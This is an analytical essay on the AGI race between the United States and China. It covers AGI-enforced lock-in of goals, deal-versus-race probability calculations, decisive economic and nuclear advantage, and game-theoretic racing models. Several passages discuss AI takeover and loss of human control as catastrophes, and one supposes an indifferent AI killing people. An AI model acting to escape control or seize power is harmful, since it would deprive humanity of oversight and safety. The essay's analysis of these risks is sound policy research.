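The most general method is to preserve goals in software. "AGI and Lock-in", a paper by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that institutions run by AGI could keep the same goals indefinitely. In Forethought's summary, the ruling power writes a constitution, which can be very complex, and trains an AGI to understand and enforce it. It makes every military and police system obey the constitution and stop anyone from building disloyal systems. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single accident can destroy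 them all. As the working AGIs learn and change, the ruling power reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court.

Finnveden and colleagues call a feature of society locked in once the range of its likely long-run outcomes has narrowed sharply, even if society can still change. By this definition, a dictator who could step down at any time but almost certainly never will has locked in his rule.

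External shocks might also become rarer. Once scientists had discovered nearly everything, no invention could upset the existing order. Better forecasting would prevent many of the blunders that have brought down past rulers. If star systems prove much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first might keep them for as long as they like.

A ruler would not need all these advantages at the start. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which a government secure for ten years uses that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. Even with a 5% chance of failing at each stage, the government would have about a 70% chance of completing seven stages, which would take more than 1,200 years. To have a good chance of lasting for millions of years, it would have to keep reducing the risk of failure at each stage.

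### The weakest step

In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"*, the writer lists lock-in among the weakest parts of his series' argument that this century may matter more than any other. He calls his treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and notes that no in-depth technical report supports it. "AGI and Lock-in" has since supplied much of the missing detail.

The weakest step in the argument now is probably the claim that an AGI would faithfully serve a ruler's goals for ages. Computers can copy a file perfectly, but nobody yet knows how to make sure that an AGI has the intended goals in the first place. Reloading the original AGI would reveal whether later systems had drifted from it, but not whether it was flawed from the start. The original would also have to judge a world very different from the one it learned about. Similarly, if James Madison could be consulted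 today, he could explain what he meant by freedom of the press, but he might have no useful opinion on whether a digital mind with a million copies should get a million votes.

This problem is a bigger obstacle to rule for millions of years than to rule for centuries, because a long-lived dictator could correct his loyal machines' mistakes as he went along. The harder AI is to control, the less likely a victorious rival is to build a lasting tyranny and the more likely it is to lose control of its systems. Advocates of racing often treat these two fears separately. A government can reasonably worry about both, but evidence that strengthens one should usually weaken the other.

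### When a deal is more dangerous than a race

Neither a race nor a deal can rule out a rival's victory, so a government can only choose whichever makes that victory less likely. In the earlier example, the state has a 60% chance of winning a race, and the risk of catastrophe is 20% in a race and 10% under a deal. A race therefore ends in rival rule with probability 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32.

Suppose a deal that avoids catastrophe later collapses with probability d, and the rival wins half the time after a collapse. The deal then ends in rival rule with probability 0.9 × d × 0.5, or 0.45d. This is higher than 0.32 only if d is above about 0.71. So even a government that cared only about avoiding the rival's rule should accept a deal it expected to collapse two times out of three.

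If the rival always wins after a collapse, perhaps because it uses the deal to prepare in secret and breaks it only when ready, the threshold falls to about 0.36. If a collapse instead gives the rival the same 40% chance of winning that it has in a race today, the threshold is about 0.89. The case for racing therefore depends on both how likely a deal is to collapse and who would be ahead if it did.

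These calculations assume that a divided world is acceptable. Someone who cannot accept the rival permanently ruling anyone would also object to the rival getting half the world in a successful deal. If they measured the harm by the share of the world the rival controlled, its expected share would be 45% under an even split, whether or not the deal held, compared with 32% in a race. Racing would then be better however reliable the deal was.

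Caplan's history gives a reason not to measure the harm this way, because a tyranny over half the world would still have free neighbours. AI could weaken those neighbours' influence, since a ruler who never dies has no successors for them to impress, and strong defences could protect a backward state from conquest. But if the rival ruled everywhere, it would have no free neighbours to influence it.

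### Whether tyranny is worse than extinction

The thresholds so far also ignore extinction and AI takeover. Suppose the government considers its own victory and a lasting deal equally acceptable, and counts a catastrophe as w times as bad as the rival's rule. If the rival wins half the time after a collapse, the deal is the more dangerous choice when

d > (0.32 + 0.1w) / 0.45

If the rival always wins after a collapse, the divisor is 0.9.

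| How bad a catastrophe is | Threshold for d if the rival wins half of collapses | Threshold for d if the rival always wins |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Half as bad as rival rule | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| As bad as rival rule | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| Twice as bad as rival rule | None: the deal is always safer | 0.58 |

If the rival wins half the time when a deal collapses, the deal is always safer once a catastrophe is at least 1.3 times as bad as the rival's rule. The calculation leaves out catastrophes that follow a collapse, such as a war or a reckless new race. Including them would lower the thresholds. Two governments that agree on every probability could still choose differently if they rank the disasters differently.

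Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, which would at least end suffering. Part of the reason is that whoever ends up in charge might be cruel. MacAskill thinks people who seize absolute power are more likely than others to be sadists or psychopaths, and so more likely to torture their enemies for entertainment.

Another of MacAskill's arguments implies that even a fairly mild tyranny could be worse than extinction. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe, so extinction would leave the region empty only about a quarter of the time. A human tyranny that spread through space would occupy the region and keep other civilisations out. This counts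 in favour of extinction only if the replacement civilisation would be better than the tyranny, which is very hard to judge.

The argument does not apply to AI takeover, because the AI would probably build a growing civilisation of its own. MacAskill suspects that most of his readers would expect a future run by an AI to be worse than one run by a human tyrant. He argues that anyone willing to make that judgment should also be willing to judge between American and Chinese dominance. A tyrant would probably share some human pleasures and attachments, while an AI might have none of them. But a tyrant could be cruel, whereas an AI indifferent to people might kill them without wanting them to suffer.

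There are strong reasons to think extinction is worse than permanent totalitarian rule. Caplan argues that totalitarian regimes needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power, and used most of it to force unwilling people to change. A ruler who could make people docile with drugs or genetic engineering would have less use for terror. Those people's lives might be worth much less than free ones, but they would not resemble life in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. People who survive a tyranny can also rebuild if it ends. Even in Cambodia, where the Khmer Rouge killed a larger proportion of the population than any other totalitarian regime, three-quarters of the people were still alive after three years. MacAskill acknowledges that a worldwide dictator might also reconsider or give up power.

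The likely rival is also less extreme than the regimes that inspire this fear. Caplan describes China since Deng as authoritarian, not totalitarian, and notes that many authoritarian governments provide reasonable prosperity. Permanent rule by such a government would be a terrible loss of freedom, but most people living under one today would not prefer everyone to be dead. Ranking a rival's rule below extinction makes sense mainly if one thinks the rival is fairly likely to become far crueller once nobody can resist it.

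### The same fear in Beijing

Chinese leaders can make the same calculation. With these numbers, a race ends in American rule with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If each side would win half the time after a collapse, a deal ends in American rule with probability 0.45d, which is always lower. Fear alone should therefore lead China to accept even a very unreliable deal. But if its leaders believe the United States would always win after a collapse, they should race when d is above about 0.53.

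Fear should therefore make the weaker side more willing to settle than the stronger one, unless the weaker side expects the stronger to cheat. Each government may assume the other would come out ahead after a collapse, but they cannot both be right.

MacAskill illustrates the symmetry by asking whether his readers would want to risk a future fascist takeover, and whether fascists would want to risk their regime falling to communism or liberal democracy. People on either side could feel that it would be morally reckless not to secure their own rule.

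The comparison with insurance fails because insuring a house doesn't make a fire more likely, whereas a bid for dominance encourages the rival to race, as Tegmark objected. If China responded to an American bid with a much larger effort, and this reduced the American chance of winning from 60% to 50%, the probability that a race ended in Chinese rule would rise from 0.32 to 0.40. The deal would then be safer unless its chance of collapse exceeded about 89%. These figures don't include any increase in the danger of war or of losing control of AI.

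### Tyranny at home

Victory over a foreign adversary would not protect a country from its own government. Amodei ranks those he fears might use AI to seize or abuse power, putting the Chinese Communist Party first and democracies with advanced AI second, ahead of other autocracies and AI companies. He compares democracies to an immune system, which fights disease but can also attack the body. A leader who used AI this way would need few accomplices, as in the AI-enabled coups discussed earlier.

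The change might also be gradual and popular. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, Rose Hadshar of Forethought describes a future America in which the candidate who offers voters the most generous material benefits wins. People go along with this because they are getting rich, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy, direct investment and shape what everyone hears. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that written protections might not help much, because people in authority could remove them once they became inconvenient.

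Caplan guesses that there is a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand. His guess drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. He expects any world government to start out democratic, so the 25% risk applies to well-meaning winners as well as hostile ones.

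Suppose an American victory had a 25% chance of turning into a permanent tyranny as bad as the rival's. A race would then end in tyranny of either kind with probability 0.32 + 0.48 × 0.25 = 0.44. An American victory after a deal collapsed would carry the same risk. If each side won half the time after a collapse, the deal would end in tyranny with probability 0.9 × d × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25), or about 0.56d. The deal would be more likely than the race to end in tyranny only if d were above about 0.78. If the rival always won after a collapse, the threshold would be about 0.49.

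Seeking dominance could itself increase the risk of totalitarianism. According to Caplan, that risk rises whenever large movements believe that only great sacrifices can save the world from a grave danger. He was thinking of demands for world government to deal with threats such as environmental collapse, but a national emergency programme to prevent permanent foreign tyranny would fit the description equally well. His estimates also count against a joint AGI project that turned into a world government, and in favour of settlements that leave many countries independent.

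Caplan also doubts the premise that one country could use AI to take over the world. In a 2006 paper, Nick Bostrom suggested that a breakthrough in a technology such as AI or nanotechnology might let a country or bloc subjugate everyone else. Caplan replied that modern communications made it "highly implausible" that the first country to make the breakthrough could keep its monopoly long enough to do this. If he is right, a government that races to prevent a rival's worldwide rule accepts a higher risk of catastrophe to avoid an unlikely outcome.

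## Whether the first state to build AGI would gain a decisive advantage

Caplan doubts that any country could keep a breakthrough to itself for long, which affects both strategies. If he is right, states would have much less to gain by gambling on dominance and less to fear from defeat. A lead could become decisive economically, if the leader's output grew until it dwarfed everyone else's, or militarily, if the leader could defeat a nuclear-armed rival without suffering retaliation.

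### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers whether the leading state could gain a decisive advantage through economic growth, which would not require it to attack anyone or break any international norm. The paper does not address whether other countries would use force to stop this, and its conclusions are tentative.

When two economies grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between them stays the same. AGI might change this, because a country could spend its output on more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output to spend on still more of them. The growth rate would then rise with the size of the economy. In Forethought's simple model, an economy that starts with output Y₀ has, after t years, an output of

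Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where k is a constant that sets the pace. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy that is 50% larger also grows 50% faster.

If a leader starts with 60 units of output and a follower with 40, and k is 1/600, the leader initially grows at 10% a year and the follower at about 6.7%.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share |
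|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 9 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 9.9 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The formula makes the leader's output infinite in year ten, which is impossible, but the conclusion doesn't depend on this. If neither economy could ever double in less than a year, the leader would reach that maximum growth rate five years before the follower. Its output would double five times in those five years, and it would end up with about 97% of the total.

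The example treats each economy as self-contained, but countries trade, so the size of a whole trading bloc matters more. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if it cut itself off, the rest of the world could keep trading and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore has to start with more than half of world output. The United States and its allies already produce more than half. Forethought thinks the United States might get there alone, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a comparable gain would give the United States about 70%.

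Cutting off trade would be expensive, since no country makes everything it needs. Without the Dutch company ASML, for example, the United States would have to reinvent the machines that make advanced chips. But a leader whose output was about to start doubling every year could soon recover the loss. It could also cut off trade gradually, or threaten to do so unless other countries accepted terms that preserved its lead.

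Forethought is much less sure that the leader could stop its technology from spreading. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. A rival can also train its own model on the outputs of one it rents, or take a robot apart to copy its design. Even without copying, trade would spread the technology. American AI would be most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. If American companies competed to show German factories how to build advanced robots, for example, both those robots and the next generation they built would be in Germany.

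A country or bloc could outgrow the rest of the world only if it had more than half of world output, was willing to give up some income, and could stop its own companies from making profitable sales abroad. Forethought suggests two groups that might try. One is an American-led coalition that extended its chip controls to exclude authoritarian countries from AGI. The other is a small group that had seized power in a coup and used obedient AI to run the economy.

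Coalition members might hesitate because they could be left behind next. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Forethought thinks a shared ideology could overcome this fear.

A country might also make a temporary lead permanent by claiming the Sun's energy in space. Less than a billionth of that energy reaches Earth, and a country with 90% of world output might claim 90% of the rest. It would keep that share even after its rivals had copied all its technology. It is less clear that a country with 60% of world output could claim nearly everything, because its rivals would see what was at stake.

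### When an early lead lasts

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models the same question for RAND. The model has a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it, and in hardware. If hardware is plentiful and the leader's initial head start is over, two equations govern the result:

change in quality gap = λₓ × quality gap + β × deployment gap

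change in deployment gap = ρ × quality gap + λ_z × deployment gap

A negative λ means that a gap tends to close by itself, as the follower copies the leader. β measures how much a country improves its AI by using it, and ρ measures how much better AI leads to wider use. Even if both gaps tend to close, the lead grows when βρ is greater than λₓλ_z. Suppose each gap would shrink by 20% a year by itself, so that λₓλ_z is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, βρ is 0.01 and the lead fades. If both are 0.3, βρ is 0.09 and the lead grows. A lead can therefore last even if AI doesn't improve itself. If it does, λₓ can be positive, in which case the lead grows whatever the values of β and ρ.

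A shortage of chips can widen the leader's advantage, rather than help the follower catch up, if the leader spends its extra income on chips. The leader can then use more AI, learn more from using it and earn still more, while the follower cannot afford to keep up.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with parameter values drawn from wide ranges and a head start of 3 to 24 months. In about a fifth of them, the follower caught up or was on course to. In about half, the leader was at least 100 times richer than the follower within 20 years. In the rest, the lead kept growing, but so slowly that after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30% richer.

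These proportions depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose for the parameters, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma let λₓ vary from −0.30 to 0.50, so roughly five in eight simulations were run on the assumption that AI progress feeds on itself. Those simulations produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps. By a rough calculation, almost four in five of those simulations ended in a hundredfold gap, compared with about one in twenty of the rest. The length of the head start mattered less. Extending it from 3 months to 24 raised the share of simulations ending in a hundredfold gap from 46% to 62% when investment responded quickly, and hardly changed how often the follower caught up.

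Self-reinforcing leads took about ten years on average to reach a hundredfold gap. Sytsma tested whether a follower could prevent that gap if it waited until the leader was five times richer before trying to restrict the leader's chips, supply chains and learning. The strongest restrictions worked in only 12% of the self-reinforcing cases, compared with 93% of the others. A follower that expects AI to improve itself therefore has a reason to sabotage the leader early, as MAIM's proponents predict.

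The model omits war, alliances and loss of control over AI, and Sytsma does not claim that a much richer country could dictate to a poorer one. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace gave a reason to doubt that it could in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output, yet they have little ability to make it do anything it strongly opposes.

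### The comparison with the Gulf War

Aschenbrenner expects the leader to turn its technology into overwhelming force. His main historical example in Situational Awareness is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had roughly equal numbers but weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks.

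This shows that better technology can destroy a large conventional army. But the coalition already had its weapons and had trained with them. A country with the best AI would still have to design, build and test new weapons, and another country might have more factories. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., RAND, 2026) advises the American military to use AI for mass and deception, among other things. A country with weaker models but a large industrial base could also use AI for both.

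Defeating an army is also easier than ruling a country. The coalition left Saddam Hussein in power, and Winter-Levy points out that the United States lost in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite far better technology. The most important difference is that Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner recognises this, which is why he also argues that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power.

### Whether AI could prevent nuclear retaliation

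An attacker could try to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once, cut them off from the people who order their use, or shoot down any surviving missiles. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology and national security official, think AI could help with each but would probably not make any of these methods reliable. Pimpale argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) that by the mid-2030s a large AI lead could make a combination of them affordable.

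Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. Pimpale proposes detecting their wakes with radar satellites, searching with lasers that reach about 200 metres down in clear weather, and then following the submarines with underwater drones. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, studied the main candidate technologies, including space-based and quantum sensors. He found that only AI analysis of passive sonar would improve detection, and only gradually, so a serious threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

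Sanchez limits this conclusion to submarine forces that can survive today, and countries differ in how well they can hide theirs. Stefanick (2025) notes that American missile submarines have direct access to tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Soviet submarines had to pass through narrow gaps to reach the Atlantic, and the US Navy was fairly good at tracking them between the 1960s and 1980s. Chinese and Russian submarines generally stay closer to home, where their own forces can protect them but an enemy has less water to search. An American lead in AI might therefore threaten China's deterrent sooner than a Chinese lead would threaten America's.

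China and Russia also have missiles on trucks, which AI could probably find more easily. Computers are good at spotting known objects in huge collections of satellite images, and public parades show what the trucks look like. But the defender can cheaply hang netting over roads, build decoys or drive the trucks faster, none of which requires advanced AI. The political scientist Edward Geist argues that AI could even help deception more than detection. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports his description of AI as a "fog of war machine".

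An attacker also has to find every launcher and submarine. If it had a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 mobile launchers, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 37% chance of destroying them all. If it had a 95% chance against each of six submarines, it would have a 74% chance of destroying all six, and a single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. The chances may not be independent, since one breakthrough in sensors could expose every submarine at once, and one undetected countermeasure could hide them all.

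Command systems may be the most uncertain target, because AI has become very good at finding flaws in software. Pimpale suggests that an attacker could use such flaws to confuse or delay a response. Nuclear states protect themselves with separate networks, bunkers (some 700 metres underground), and orders that still apply if the government is destroyed. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, and the Soviet Union built a system that would trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead. An attacker could not test its malware on the real networks without appearing to start a war.

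Pimpale's argument about missile defence depends mostly on cost. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. If AI reduced the cost of the interceptor to $100,000, the attacker would run out first. Pimpale supports this with the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28–48% of their money on research, 21–22% on administration and 31–51% on making the product.

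These figures alone do not support a tenfold fall in cost. If AI made all the research and administration free, costs would fall only two- or threefold, and a $10 million interceptor would still cost more than $3 million. Any larger saving has to come from manufacturing and parts. Pimpale gives reasons to expect one, such as navigation devices that sell for over $100,000 but contain parts worth a few thousand. Yet economic dominance could lead to military dominance even if neither cheap engineering nor better sensors did. If the leader's economy had become 100 times larger than its rival's, it could spend ten times as much on each interceptor as the rival spent on each missile and still build enough, at least if it could tell warheads from decoys.

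### How certain an attacker would need to be

A state might not launch a first strike even if it expected the strike to succeed. The forum essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that a large technological lead could make such a strike possible, but not with enough certainty to justify the risk. Lalwani doubts that a president would risk the country by trusting that an AI system had located every Chinese warhead. The United States also held back during its nuclear monopoly in the 1940s.

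How certain a government must be that a strike would succeed depends partly on how much damage it would accept. Many academics think that destroying 90% of a rival's weapons achieves little, because the other 10% would still be devastating. American policy has long aimed to limit the damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A leader who shared that view might threaten a strike that would only partly succeed, without launching it. Pimpale adds that more accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, so a strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of tens of millions. That would weaken one of the moral restraints on launching one.

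All these arguments depend on the defender having time to respond. If AI improved very quickly, the attacker might be ready first. Building thousands of interceptors or filling the ocean with sensors would warn the rival, but better analysis of data the attacker already had might not. Jim Mitre of RAND told a Senate committee that AGI might suddenly produce a decisive "wonder weapon", as The Washington Times (2025) reported. Winter-Levy accepts that a fast takeoff could create dangerous periods, though he expects armies and governments to adopt the technology more slowly than it improves.

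### How far ahead the United States is

The American lead in models is probably a matter of months. Jie Tang predicted that a Chinese model would match Claude Mythos before the end of 2026, although he has a commercial interest in saying so. Released models may also be a poor guide to the gap, since a laboratory can keep its strongest system for its own research.

The United States has a clearer lead in chips, which its export rules are meant to protect. In 2024 Aschenbrenner judged that Huawei's Ascend 910B gave between a third and half as much performance for the money as an equivalent Nvidia chip. A country can make up for that by spending more if it can make enough chips. He also expected American algorithms to become worth as much as a tenfold or even hundredfold increase in computing power, if American laboratories could keep them secret.

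China has the advantage in industry and electricity supply, and is building more nuclear warheads. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* describes a shift from a nuclear balance between two powers to one among three, so an American government planning to disarm China would also have to consider Russia.

RAND describes AI competition as five races: to develop AGI, to use AI in the armed forces, to adopt it across the economy, to dominate the global market, and to manage its risks. The United States could lead in developing AGI and still lose the race to adopt AI across the economy. A lead of a few months in models would be decisive only if progress were self-reinforcing enough to overcome China's advantages elsewhere. Sytsma's results also depend mainly on that assumption.

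### What this implies for the odds

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, argue that if nuclear deterrence survives AGI, the winner of the race will not rule the world. On the evidence, deterrence is more likely than not to survive for at least the next decade, unless AI improves explosively. The probability p of total victory is therefore probably well below the 60% in the earlier examples, and the rival's chance is lower too. If a race avoids catastrophe, the most likely result may be that no state achieves total victory.

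How this affects a state depends on how it values control. In the earlier example, the risk of catastrophe was 20% in a race and 10% under a deal, and the state valued its rival's rule at 0. Suppose now that a race that avoids catastrophe has a 70% chance of ending in a stalemate, with each side holding half. The remaining 30% divides as before, into an 18% chance of total victory for the state and a 12% chance of total defeat.

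| | Race with a certain winner | Race with a 70% chance of stalemate | Deal for half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear value | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Square-root value | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

The linear state now prefers the deal, because racing has become a dangerous way to get roughly what it could have by agreement. It should settle whenever the chance of stalemate is above about 38%. The square-root state still prefers the deal, but less strongly than before, because a race is now less likely to leave it with nothing.

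A stalemate need not be equal. China's nuclear weapons could protect its territory and government, but they might not stop the United States from claiming most of the resources in space or influence over other countries. If the United States had linear values and expected to get 80% in a stalemate, a race would be worth 0.59 to it, and it should refuse any deal that offered it less than about 66%. China, if it also had linear values, would accept anything above about 23%. Both would still gain from an agreement, but the split would have to be closer to 70–30 than to 50–50.

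## How racing changes the risk of lost control and of war

The earlier examples used an assumed 20% risk of catastrophe in a race and 10% under a deal. Racing could raise the risk by leaving less time to make AI safe and by giving a frightened rival a reason to attack. Several researchers have used game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others do, to work out when a self-interested government would hold back because of such dangers.

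### From a prisoner's dilemma to a game of trust

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the choice as an advocate of racing sees it. Each country either races or holds back. In each pair of numbers, the first is a country's own result and the second is its rival's. Higher numbers are better.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Race** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

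Racing gives a country 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. Racing is better either way, so both countries race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of the danger of catastrophe. This does not change either country's choice, since racing still has the higher value whatever the other country does. They next lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because AGI may not bring a decisive advantage. That makes racing alone no better than joint restraint. Finally, they raise the value of joint restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation would reduce several dangers. The game is now a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, in which each country prefers to hold back if the other does and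 to race if the other races.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not count the danger of catastrophe against a country racing alone, though it might lose control of its AI too. Including that danger could have been enough to change the game. If it pushed the value of racing alone below 3, the value of mutual restraint, each country would prefer restraint if it expected restraint from the other, even if AGI brought a decisive advantage. If a mutual race were worse than defeat, a country should hold back even when its rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that extinction may be much worse than defeat, but they take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race.

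The numbers are only meant to rank the outcomes, so they cannot be used to calculate how much a country must trust its rival before holding back. Taken literally, the final version implies that a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) score joint restraint at 10, racing alone at 2, a mutual race at 1 and holding back alone at 0, which puts the threshold at about 11%. They conclude that checks on a rival's compliance can be far from perfect, but this depends on how much better joint restraint is than racing alone, which they do not estimate.

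### What the formal models add

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an influential early model in 2016, in which competing teams decide how much safety to give up for speed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes its main lessons as being that competition makes a disaster more likely, and so does knowing too much about a rival's progress. A team that knows it is slightly behind can work out how much caution it must sacrifice to get ahead.

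Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, object that the early model leaves out what motivates the players to invest. Their own model, written for RAND, has two identical countries, each of which develops AI either at a baseline pace or at an accelerated pace that neglects safety. The country that builds AGI first gets A and the other gets B. If one country accelerates and the other doesn't, the slower one has a probability x of finishing first, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. The result is a prisoner's dilemma when

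(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose coming first is worth 100 to a country and coming second is worth 20. If two countries move at the same speed, each has a 50% chance of finishing first. If one accelerates alone, its chance rises to 70%, so it expects to gain 0.2 × 80 = 16. If both countries put the expected harm from the added danger below 16, both accelerate. If they put it higher, joint restraint becomes stable, but so does joint acceleration, because neither wants to be the only one holding back.

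In this model, a country never does better by holding back while its rival accelerates, because the model assumes that two accelerating countries are no more dangerous than one. A country whose rival accelerates faces the full danger whatever it does, so it may as well compete. If a second country's racing added more than 16 to the cost in the example, that country would do better to stay out. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among those that later work could change.

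They also model a repeated game in which AGI has a fixed chance of arriving in each round. Restraint is easier to sustain while AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, because ordinary returns from AI matter more than the gain from reaching AGI first, and each country can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. This works only if joint restraint earns more in the meantime than joint acceleration. It might, if racing wastes money, but companies that expect speed to bring them customers evidently believe otherwise. If the advantage of finishing first outweighs the danger, restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI approaches.

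Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries agree on the risks and are equally capable. Roussel and colleagues drop the assumption of equal capability and have a leader and a laggard choose between racing and pausing. Their model can end in a safe win, a safe loss or a catastrophe. In their model, a country that wins by racing causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, while one that wins after pausing never does. They score the winner's advantage and how bad a catastrophe is separately, but the results depend only on v, the value of the rival's future.

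Suppose two countries are equally capable and technological uncertainty is low. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 0.5 + 0.5v. If one races while the other pauses, it has a 69.5% chance of winning safely, a 12.3% chance of causing a catastrophe and an 18.2% chance of losing, which is worth 0.695 + 0.182v. Pausing is therefore better when v is above about 0.61. The same method gives the other thresholds implied by their formulas:

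| Lowest v at which a country pauses | If the rival pauses | Even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equally capable countries | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Equally capable, with more technological uncertainty | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| A leader with an 88% chance of winning at equal caution | Always, unless v is well below 0 | 0.57 |
| The laggard in that contest | 0.78 | 0.94 |

Roussel and colleagues name four possible situations. If two equally capable countries both put v below 0.61, they race ("Preemption"). If both put it between 0.61 and 0.90, they face the trust dilemma. Above 0.90, each pauses whatever the other does ("Safe Harmony"). The fourth situation, "Subversion", can arise when one country is ahead. For example, if both put v at 0.7, the leader pauses and the laggard races, which raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Uncertainty makes pausing more attractive because sacrificing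 safety is then less likely to decide who wins.

A government that considers its rival's rule nearly as bad as extinction will race if the two are evenly matched, even if it fully accepts that AI is dangerous. To hold back, it would also need to think defeat tolerable compared with extinction, or believe that racing would do little to improve its chances of winning.

The model's "pause" is closer to perfectly careful development than to a moratorium, because a country that pauses can still build superintelligence and win. The 15% figure is also rough. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which 38% to 51% of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes such as permanent loss of human control. Those surveys concern the total danger from AI, but the model's figure should cover only the danger that racing adds.

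Roussel and colleagues believe that governments increasingly recognise the danger, which would make a moratorium more likely. They cite a 2023 poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatened humanity, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit that year, and the safety institutes that several governments then founded. However, the US government's 2025 AI plan put winning the race first. A voter or official can also fear AI but fear China more, so evidence of worry about AI does not establish a high v.

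Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies instead of states. Each company divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes disaster less likely. When the same total resources are spread across more companies, the industry puts more into speed and less into safety. Above a critical market size, companies race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of disaster depends on whether the market is above or below that critical size.

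The proposed remedies help only under some conditions. They include mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public developer that joins the race. These results do not apply directly to governments, which can sign treaties or go to war. But each national effort consists partly of competing companies, so a government could reduce competitive pressure at home by merging them, though this would concentrate power.

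States may also race against their better judgment. Tan points out in *The Suicide Region* that standard investment theory predicts delay when an outcome is extremely uncertain, yet the United States and China are speeding up while acknowledging that AGI could end in catastrophe. Tan explains this as a preemption game, in which whoever waits may lose the prize to a rival.

### Whether the case for racing defeats itself

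Katzke and Futerman accept that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about survival. They argue that these beliefs, which motivate a race, also make racing extremely dangerous.

Rivals might attack an American project for the same reasons that MAIM's proponents expect sabotage. Katzke and Futerman describe three ways the United States could avoid an attack, and find problems with each. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing and there would be no need to beat them. It might hide the project, but it would need data centres too large to conceal. Or its rivals might believe they could win, but that implies a close contest in which the United States has no time to spare for safety. Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of a comfortable lead for safety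 work requires the kind of lead that would give a rival the most reason to attack. Spying creates a similar problem, because China would erase the American lead if it could steal the models, and would have more reason to use force if it couldn't.

The same beliefs also make losing control more likely and more harmful. To overpower every army and every other advanced AI, a system would have to improve too fast for anyone to easily develop new ways to control it. Losing control of a system that powerful would also do the most harm. Even if people kept control of it, a race would increase the danger of tyranny at home, because they would build it quickly and in secret, with little democratic oversight.

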